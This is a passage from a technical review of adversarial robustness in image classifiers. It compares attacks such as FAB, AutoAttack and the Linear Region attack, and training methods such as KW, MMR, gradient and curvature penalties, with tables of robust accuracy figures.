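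| ℓ2 radius | PGD, 100 starts | Linear Region attack | FAB, 1 start | FAB, 10 starts | FAB, 100 starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 89.8% | 73.6% | 84.2% | 70.6% | 65.4% |
| 1.5 | 77.0% | 25.8% | 47.0% | 20.6% | 12.2% |
| 2.0 | 57.8% | 3.2% | 15.6% | 1.8% | 0.2% |
| 2.5 | 36.4% | 0.4% | 3.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 3.0 | 13.4% | 0.0% | 1.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

With ten starts, FAB matched or beat region search at every radius. The average length of the successful perturbations was 1.12 for FAB, 1.25 for the Linear Region attack, 1.76 for CW and 4.95 for DeepFool.

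Croce and Hein think FAB succeeds on this network because it uses the gradient's direction and ignores its size. The long perturbations that DeepFool found suggest that FAB's long steps may also help. Both attacks step to an estimated decision boundary, which is far away where the margin changes slowly. A long step can push many pixels past their thresholds at once and turn on their filters. DeepFool then stops, while FAB moves back towards the original image with those filters still on. PGD can't step that far out because it has to stay within the radius.

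FAB normally starts from the test image or from random points near it, so its results show that breaking this network requires neither the convex programs nor a start near another class. The Linear Region attack's average advantage over CW also came mostly from this network. Over all 30 combinations of network and ℓ2 radius, average robust accuracy was 45.1% under CW and 37.0% under the Linear Region attack. When Croce and Hein excluded the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network, the averages were 40.9% and 40.3%, and the advantage fell from 8.1 points to 0.6. FAB with 100 starts still had the lowest average, at 39.6%.

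FAB was also much faster. It took about 3.4 hours to attack 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with 100 starts, and about 20 minutes with ten. The Linear Region attack took 150 hours for 500 images, almost 90 times as long per image as FAB with 100 starts. The two papers may have used different graphics cards, but hardware alone can't explain a difference that large.

Croce and Hein then tested attacks on ResNet-50 networks, using a version of ImageNet with fewer classes. They left out the Linear Region attack because it "hardly scales" to models of that size. PGD with ten starts did slightly better in ℓ2 than FAB with ten, reducing accuracy to 31.8% on average compared with 33.2%. FAB had replaced region search as the more reliable attack on small networks, but PGD was still useful on large ones.

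### AutoAttack

The same two researchers soon combined FAB with three other attacks. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* introduced AutoAttack, which runs all four and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of Auto-PGD (APGD), which chooses its own step size. APGD starts with steps of twice the radius and checks its progress at fixed points in the run. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.

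One version of APGD uses cross-entropy and the other a new loss, the difference of logits ratio:

−(f_c − highest rival logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit).

With logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class correct, the new loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying all three logits by 1,000 doesn't change the loss, so inflating the logits can't shrink the gradient to zero as it does with cross-entropy. The new loss made more difference than the automatic step size. Over 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. APGD lowered this to 54.0% with cross-entropy and to 48.5% with the new loss.

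The other two members of the ensemble are FAB and the random-search Square Attack. Results on three CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of about 8/255 show why the ensemble needs different kinds of attack:

| Network | Originally reported | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, new loss | FAB | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
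| New training loss (Pang and colleagues) | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| k-winners-take-all (Xiao and colleagues) | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

FAB broke no images on the k-winners-take-all network. Square Attack did best there because it doesn't need a reliable gradient. It was also the strongest of the four attacks on all nine MNIST networks in the study.

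AutoAttack found a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for 48 of 49 deterministic defences. The reduction exceeded 10 points for 13 of them and 30 points for eight. For the remaining defence, AutoAttack's figure was only 0.03 points higher than the original, which came from PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps. AutoAttack uses only 100 steps for each run of APGD or FAB. Croce and Hein proposed it as the minimum test for any new defence, not as the strongest possible attack.

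Region search isn't part of the ensemble, and it would have been a poor fit. Of the 49 networks, 43 had been trained for ℓ∞ robustness, while the fast solver from 2019 handles only ℓ2. An attack that takes 18 minutes per image would also have been too slow for a test that researchers were meant to run routinely. The ensemble already included Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients and also works on networks without linear regions.

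### Evaluation practice since AutoAttack

AutoAttack became the basis of RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. For each defence, the leaderboard shows the accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate, so a stronger attack of any kind can correct an entry. By 2022, RobustBench listed more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). That paper replaces AutoAttack's hand-picked ensemble with an automatic search for a good combination, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks.

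PGD is still widely used. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) describe it as one of the de facto methods for evaluating image classifiers in ℓ∞, and say that 1,000 steps or more are usually recommended. They report that on ImageNet, fixed-step PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy found by RobustBench's ensemble, which uses much more compute. This is compatible with AutoAttack's large corrections, because the largest of those came from defences that masked their gradients, whereas Doldo and colleagues tested networks trained for robustness in the same norm as the attack.

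They contribute a way to run PGD with less computation and the same result. With a fixed step size and no randomness after the start, PGD repeats itself forever once it returns to an earlier perturbation. This often happens at the edge of the ℓ∞ ball when the image is robust. The program stores a short fingerprint, or hash, of each perturbation and stops when one recurs, which saves up to 96% of the steps, depending on the network. Stopping as soon as the class changes saves more, because on an undefended ImageNet network the median attack succeeds after three steps.

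New attacks often beat older ones in tests with differing settings and numbers of passes through the network, which weakens the comparison. *AttackBench* (2024) gives every gradient-based attack the same maximum number of forward and backward passes and scores how close each comes to the optimal solution. It also reports that implementation faults prevent many attacks from finding better solutions, or from running at all.

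The 2018 and 2019 comparisons would not meet this standard. Croce and colleagues gave the Linear Region attack nearly three times as much computing time as CW, and CW apparently failed on the large residual network because of its settings. With equal computing time, region search would probably have compared worse on CIFAR-10, where it already had no advantage. The result on the ℓ∞-trained MNIST network would hardly have changed, because ten times as many iterations barely helped CW there, lowering its figure at radius 2.0 only from 65.2% to 64.4%.

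It is unclear whether anyone still runs the Linear Region attack in new evaluations. Its code is public, but AutoAttack doesn't include it, and FAB was stronger and faster on the networks where both were tested. Searches over activation patterns have been used more recently on small networks, where BaB-Attack finds adversarial examples for a few images on which AutoAttack fails.

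## What training for smoothness or larger regions gains and loses

Training makes a network more robust only if it moves the decision boundary away from the data. Two methods from 2018 and 2019 directly push the boundary away and also make the resulting robustness easier to prove. Smoothness penalties instead act on the slope or curvature of the loss, so checking whether they also move the boundary requires a strong attack.

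### Maximum-margin regularisation

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, build a penalty from two distances, both of which follow from the affine functions in the region around an input x:

- d_B is the distance from x to the nearest border of its linear region. For each hidden unit, divide the size of the pre-activation by the length of its gradient, then take the smallest result.
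- d_D is the distance to the decision boundary that the region's own affine function predicts, which is also DeepFool's first estimate.

For ℓ2 perturbations the gradient's length is its ℓ2 norm, and for ℓ∞ perturbations it is its ℓ1 norm.

If d_D is no larger than d_B, the predicted boundary point lies inside the region, and d_D is exactly the size of the minimal adversarial perturbation. (Limits on pixel values could only make it larger.) Otherwise the class can't change within a distance of d_B, so d_B is a certificate. At the toy network's test input (0.5, 0.5), d_B is 0.5 and d_D is 1.5, so the certified radius is 0.5, while the true distance is 1.118. At the input (1.8, 0.2), d_B is 0.8 and d_D is 0.2, so the minimal perturbation has size exactly 0.2. *Robustness Certificates Against Adversarial Examples for ReLU Networks* (Singla and Feizi, 2019) uses the same two distances as a certificate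 and reports that it is about ten times faster to compute than earlier ones.

Maximum-margin regularisation (MMR) adds the following penalty to the cross-entropy loss of each training image:

λ · [max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D)].

Here d_D is negative if the network misclassifies the image. Each term becomes zero once its distance reaches the target γ_B or γ_D. Scaling up the logits doesn't lower this penalty, so training can reduce it only by moving the borders or the decision boundary.

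In practice, MMR averages each term over several of the nearest borders and boundaries, and reduces their number as training proceeds. The toy network shows why averaging helps. Suppose both targets are 1, and training changes the second unit from ReLU(x2 − 1) to ReLU(x2 − 1.5). The unit's border moves from 0.5 to 1 away from the test input, and the minimal perturbation grows from 1.118 to 1.5. The first unit's border is still 0.5 away, so a region term that used only the nearest border would stay at 0.5. Averaged over both borders, the term falls from 0.5 to 0.25.

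#### What the region term contributes

Croce and colleagues also trained networks with only the decision-boundary term. On a traffic-sign network with ten hidden layers, the average ℓ2 distance that a verifier could certify was 0.12 without the region term and 0.64 with it. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, the certified distance rose from 0.35 to 0.69, but the perturbations that CW found averaged 1.69 in both cases. Across six such comparisons, neither version had consistently larger CW distances. The region term therefore seems to help more with proving robustness than with increasing it.

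The proofs are easier because a mixed-integer solver has few uncertain units to branch over when the borders are distant. For a convolutional network with ordinary training, the solver ran for almost 2,000 minutes on 1,000 MNIST images and resolved 1% of them. With MMR training, it took between 35 and 79 minutes and resolved at least 99.3%.

MMR also allowed a much larger test of CW than the earlier one, which used 50 images on tiny networks. On a traffic-sign network with 1,024 hidden units, d_D was the exact minimum for 12,596 of the 12,630 test images. CW's perturbation was at least 10% too long on 18.5% of the test set, at least 20% too long on 9.1%, and 235% too long in the worst case. CW took 16,327 seconds, while computing the exact distances and certificates took 1,701.

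This worked only on fully connected networks. On convolutional networks, even with MMR, d_D was the exact minimum for fewer than one test image in a thousand. Larger networks should be harder still, because their borders lie closer to the data.

### Wong and Kolter's convex outer bound

Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, train a network against an upper bound on the worst loss that any allowed perturbation can cause. Their method, often called KW, starts from limits u_min and u_max on each unit's pre-activation u, as the mixed-integer method does. For each uncertain unit, KW replaces the ReLU with three inequalities on the output h:

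h ≥ 0, h ≥ u, and h ≤ u_max·(u − u_min)/(u_max − u_min).

These constraints describe a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph. Letting each state variable in the mixed-integer program take any value between 0 and 1 gives the same constraints. The relaxed network's possible outputs form a convex set that contains every output the real network can produce. If the class is the same throughout this set, the image has a certificate.

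Finding the worst point in this set is a linear program for ℓ∞ perturbations, but solving one for every image and rival class would make training far too slow. Like the 2019 region solver, KW instead uses weak duality, which means that any valid multipliers give a lower bound on the margin. It gets good multipliers from one backward pass through a slightly modified network, in which each uncertain unit has the slope u_max/(u_max − u_min).

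In the toy network with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1, the first pre-activation lies between −0.5 and 1.5 and the second between −1.5 and 0.5, so both units are uncertain. The upper sides of the triangles give h1 ≤ 0.75·(x1 + 0.5) and h2 ≤ 0.25·(x2 + 0.5). The margin is therefore at least 1.375 − 0.75·x1 − 0.5·x2. This lower bound falls to −0.15 within the ball, so KW can't certify this radius, although the network is robust out to 1.118. KW can certify a radius of up to about 0.94, which is much larger than the 0.5 that d_B gives.

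Wong and Kolter trained with a cross-entropy loss computed from the worst-case margins. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, this loss is never lower than the true worst case. On MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, their network classified 98.2% of clean images correctly, compared with 98.9% after ordinary training. It had certificates for 94.2% of the images and classified 95.9% correctly under PGD, so only 1.7% withstood the attack without a certificate.

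The method is slow because computing the limits requires a pass through the network for every input dimension and every uncertain unit. The MNIST network took five hours to train, 100 to 1,000 times as long as ordinary training.

### Both methods on the same network

Croce and colleagues compared the methods on one small convolutional architecture. Each range in the table runs from the share of images with a certificate to the share that survived PGD, a mixed-integer solver and region search.

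| Training | MNIST, clean | MNIST, robust at ℓ∞ 0.1 | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, robust at ℓ∞ 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0–26.0% | 75.37% | 0–9.0% |
| Adversarial | 99.18% | 0–97.0% | 72.96% | 11.5–47.5% |
| KW | 98.74% | 95.6% | 61.09% | 52.0–53.4% |
| MMR | 98.35% | 94.0% | 65.39% | 39.0–42.5% |
| MMR with adversarial training | 98.81% | 96.4% | 64.62% | 45.8–52.1% |

On CIFAR-10, KW's certificates cover 52.0% of the images, while attacks reduced the adversarially trained network's accuracy to 47.5%, so no future attack can reverse that order on these images. However, KW's clean accuracy was 12 points lower than that of adversarial training. On MNIST, adversarial training may well be as robust as the other methods, but the verifiers could prove nothing about its robustness. Adding MMR closed the gap between the attack and verifier bounds, with a loss of about 0.4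 points.

### What region search found on these networks

Croce and colleagues ran the Linear Region attack in ℓ2 on MMR and KW networks of this architecture, all the MMR ones with adversarial training added. On the first 500 MNIST test images, robust accuracy at ℓ2 radius 2.0 was:

| Network | PGD, 10,000 starts | CW, 100,000 iterations | Linear Region attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMR, trained in ℓ∞ | 27.0% | 41.2% | 4.8% |
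| KW, trained in ℓ∞ | 17.6% | 66.2% | 14.8% |
| MMR, trained in ℓ2 | 27.0% | 31.2% | 23.8% |
| KW, trained in ℓ2 | 36.6% | 43.8% | 29.8% |

PGD gives the wrong ranking of the networks as well as the wrong robust accuracies. The two MMR networks appear equally robust under PGD, but under region search one has five times the robust accuracy of the other. PGD also ranks the ℓ∞-trained MMR network above the ℓ∞-trained KW network, while region search ranks it below.

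The region term may contribute to this. It pushes the borders of inactive units away from an image, so gradients carry no information about those units until the perturbation is fairly large. Croce and colleagues didn't test this, and it can't be the full explanation, because PGD was off by only 3.2 points on the ℓ2-trained MMR network.

None of these results contradicts a certificate. The ℓ2 networks were trained for a radius of 0.3, and the attack used radii from 1.0 to 3.0. The ℓ∞ networks were trained for 0.1 in ℓ∞, which guarantees ℓ2 robustness only up to length 0.1, because an ℓ2 perturbation can put its whole length into one pixel. Croce and colleagues chose larger radii because the existing bounds already left little doubt about robustness at the training radius. For example, the ℓ2-trained KW network has certificates at 0.3 for 94.0% of the MNIST test set.

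Some robustness seems to extend beyond the radius used in training. At radius 2.0, the ℓ2-trained KW network had a robust accuracy of 29.8%, compared with 0.2% for the normally trained MNIST network from the main experiments. However, the two networks have different architectures, and an attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

On CIFAR-10, the training radius was 0.1 in ℓ2 and the test radii ranged from 0.25 to 1.25. Robust accuracy was at most 2.4 points lower under the Linear Region attack than under the best gradient attack, so the gradient attacks had given fairly accurate estimates of robustness.

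Current certified training draws more on KW's approach than on MMR's. The interval bounds that Melis and colleagues describe in 2026 are a simpler version of KW's enclosure. Pushing region borders away would still reduce verifiers' work, but the evidence that larger regions make networks more robust is only correlational.

### Penalising the gradient

The oldest smoothness penalty adds the length of the loss gradient to the loss:

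ℓ(x) + λ‖∇ℓ(x)‖.

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the gradient penalty in 1992 as "double backpropagation", according to *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2017). If the loss were affine around x, the worst perturbation of size ε would raise it by ε times the dual norm of its gradient. Setting the penalty's weight λ to ε therefore makes the penalised loss an estimate of the worst-case loss. *Lipschitz regularized Deep Neural Networks generalize and are adversarially robust* (2018) interprets the penalty as the regularisation that one-step adversarial training produces.

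The estimate can be far too low. At the toy network's test input, with ℓ2 perturbations of up to 1.2, the estimated maximum rise in loss is 0.22, but the true maximum is 0.59. The worst perturbation turns on the second unit, which contributes nothing to the gradient at x. The penalty also covers only the kind of perturbation it measures. *Improving Resistance to Adversarial Deformations by Regularizing Gradients* (2020) penalises the gradient with respect to small shifts in pixel position, to address attacks that move pixels instead of changing their values.

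Early results from penalizing input gradients were mixed, and *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) acknowledges that the penalty had not matched adversarial training with multi-step attacks. Computing the penalty normally requires backpropagating through a gradient, which is too slow for ImageNet. The 2019 method uses finite differences to estimate the gradient's length from the change in the loss over a short step. The paper claims that this method is competitive with adversarial training in a fraction of the time, and supports the claim with certificates as well as attacks.

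The best evidence comes from *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024), which applies a gradient penalty to a Swin Transformer on ImageNet. Under AutoAttack in ℓ∞, the network reached 92% of the robust accuracy that state-of-the-art adversarial training achieves, with slightly higher clean accuracy. Training used only unperturbed images and took 60% as much computation as adversarial training with three PGD steps.

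Gradient masking is unlikely to explain so much robustness, because AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients. The architecture may have helped, because a Swin Transformer uses GELU, so a penalty on the network's gradient can also affect units just below their threshold. But GELU isn't piecewise linear, so a search over linear regions can't check the result.

### Penalising curvature

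The inventors of DeepFool proposed a penalty on curvature, known as CURE. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, observed that adversarial training greatly reduces the curvature of the loss around the data, and asked whether reducing the curvature directly would have the same effect. CURE adds

λ‖∇ℓ(x + hz) − ∇ℓ(x)‖²,

where h is a step length and z is a vector of length 1 along the sign of the loss gradient. The penalty is small if the gradient barely changes over the step.

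On the toy network, z points along x1 because the loss gradient at the test input has no x2 component. A step along z never crosses the second unit's border, however long it is, so CURE can't detect the slope that makes the nearest adversarial example possible. In an image network, the step usually crosses many borders, but it still samples only one direction.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues claimed that their method, CURE, gave robustness "on par" with adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, they reported a robust accuracy of 41.4%, which AutoAttack later lowered to 38.5% on a network with 83.1% clean accuracy. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues lost about as much under AutoAttack (3.0 points, against 2.9 for CURE). Most of CURE's measured robustness therefore held up, as it did for adversarial training, but "on par" was generous, because the adversarially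 trained network kept 44.0%.

*Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) derives a certified radius from a bound on the network's curvature. During training, it rewards large radii only for images that the network classifies correctly. A version that needs less computation penalises the curvature bound itself. If each layer is built so that it can't stretch distances, the network's bound is the sum of the layers' bounds. The method needs smooth activation functions, because the slope of a ReLU network jumps at every border between linear regions, so its curvature has no finite bound.

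### Penalising departures from a straight line

Local linearity regularisation (LLR), from *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), searches the whole ball of allowed perturbations for the point where the affine approximation of the loss is worst. At a perturbation δ, the error of the approximation is

|ℓ(x + δ) − ℓ(x) − δᵀ∇ℓ(x)|.

LLR finds the perturbation δ where the linear approximation of the loss has the largest error, then adds λ times that error and μ times |δᵀ∇ℓ(x)| to the training loss. Both terms are needed because the loss at a perturbed image is at most the clean loss, plus the size of the change predicted by the gradient, plus the approximation error. If training penalized only the error, the loss could be linear but steep, and the image would still be easy to attack.

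This penalty can detect what the gradient penalty misses. In the toy network's ball of radius 1.2, the approximation is wrong by 0.49 at the point with the highest loss, where both units are on. But LLR has to find such a point by gradient steps, and if its search never turns on the second unit, the largest error it can find is about 0.14. LLR can therefore miss such points, as PGD can, though it needs far fewer steps per image than adversarial training usually does.

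LLR's reported robustness held up better than that of any other defence here. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the original evaluation measured 52.8% robust accuracy, and AutoAttack did not lower that figure. The network's clean accuracy was 86.3%.

### Smooth activations

*Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020) uses ordinary adversarial training with no added penalty, but replaces each ReLU with a smooth approximation. It argues that the abrupt change in a ReLU's slope weakens the attack used during training and makes the weight updates worse. With smooth activations, the attack finds harder examples for the network to learn from.

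On ImageNet, this raised the robust accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 33.0% to 42.3% and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points, with no extra computation. The comparison is fair because both versions have the same architecture. These are the original paper's figures, and a test with AutoAttack would be needed to confirm the size of the gain. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) supports the direction of the gain, citing another group that also found a smooth activation more robust than ReLU in adversarial training.

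Low curvature may matter more than smoothness. *Low Curvature Activations Reduce Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) finds that activations with low curvature largely prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on new images late in training while it continues to rise on the training images. Activations that aren't smooth also had this benefit when their curvature, suitably measured, was low.

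The choice between ReLU and a smooth activation matters less than it did in 2020, because many current architectures use GELU or SiLU anyway.

### Smoothing the loss over the weights

Recent work also smooths the loss as a function of the network's weights rather than of the image. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, study attacks that may change a limited number of pixels by any amount. A network trained against a one-step version of such an attack learns to resist only that attack, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. Zhong and colleagues trace this failure to the one-step attack choosing the wrong pixels, and find that a rugged loss surface makes it worse.

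They smooth the surface in two ways. Soft labels replace the single correct class with a spread of probabilities, taken for example from the network's own earlier predictions. A trade-off loss mixes clean and perturbed images:

(1 − α)·(clean loss) + α·(worst loss found by the attack).

With attacks on up to 20 pixels of CIFAR-10 images, and the same ResNet-18 design throughout, the results were:

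| Training | Steps | Clean accuracy | Under a gradient attack | Under random search | Under the full ensemble | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sparse adversarial training | 20 | 84.5% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% | 5 h 16 min |
| Soft labels, trade-off loss and added noise | 20 | 82.2% | 72.2% | 66.1% | 65.5% | 5 h 22 min |
| Soft labels, trade-off loss and added noise | 1 | 82.5% | 67.2% | 65.4% | 63.0% | 50 min |

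The gradient column reports results for the stronger of two versions of a sparse PGD attack. The ensemble, Sparse-AutoAttack, combines gradient attacks with random search. One-step training without smoothing gave 0.0% accuracy under the ensemble, and the trade-off loss alone raised this only to 2.6%, so most of the improvement came from soft labels.

The plain 20-step network appears to mask its gradients, since its accuracy was 75.3% under the gradient attack but only 36.2% under random search. With smoothing, the two attacks give nearly the same result. In this case, a smoother training loss made the network more robust and easier to evaluate reliably. Zhong and colleagues tested only sparse attacks this way, so the gain may not carry over to ℓ2 or ℓ∞ attacks, where a rugged loss harms one-step training less.

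### Clean accuracy and the choice of network

A drop in clean accuracy is meaningful only between networks of the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, the small network that KW used reaches 75.4% with ordinary training and 61.1% with KW, a loss of 14 points. Comparing KW's 61.1% with the 96% of the large residual network that Croce, Rauber and Hein attacked would overstate the loss as 35 points. It is also unfair to compare KW's 61.1% with LLR's 86.3%, which comes from a much larger network trained for a radius four times as large.

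*Smooth Adversarial Training* also reports 82.2% clean accuracy and 58.6% robustness for the EfficientNet-L1 network, beating the previous best defence by 9.5 and 11.6 points respectively. That comparison mixes the effect of the activation function with the effect of a larger and newer architecture, while the ResNet-50 result isolates the effect of the activation function.

Even with the same architecture, the loss in clean accuracy depends on the data and the training method. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, the small convolutional network reached 90.5% clean accuracy with ordinary training. At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1, KW reached 78.3% clean and 67.6% certified accuracy, while MMR with adversarial training reached 85.5% and 69.3%. On CIFAR-10, however, KW had the higher certified accuracy.

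Some of the lost accuracy may be due to the size of the networks. *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) cites a theorem that a model which fits its training data exactly must be very sensitive to its input somewhere, unless it has many more parameters than training examples. Networks small enough for the verifiers of 2019 could not easily be both accurate and smooth. However, the theorem assumes an exact fit, and robustly trained networks usually fit their data only approximately.
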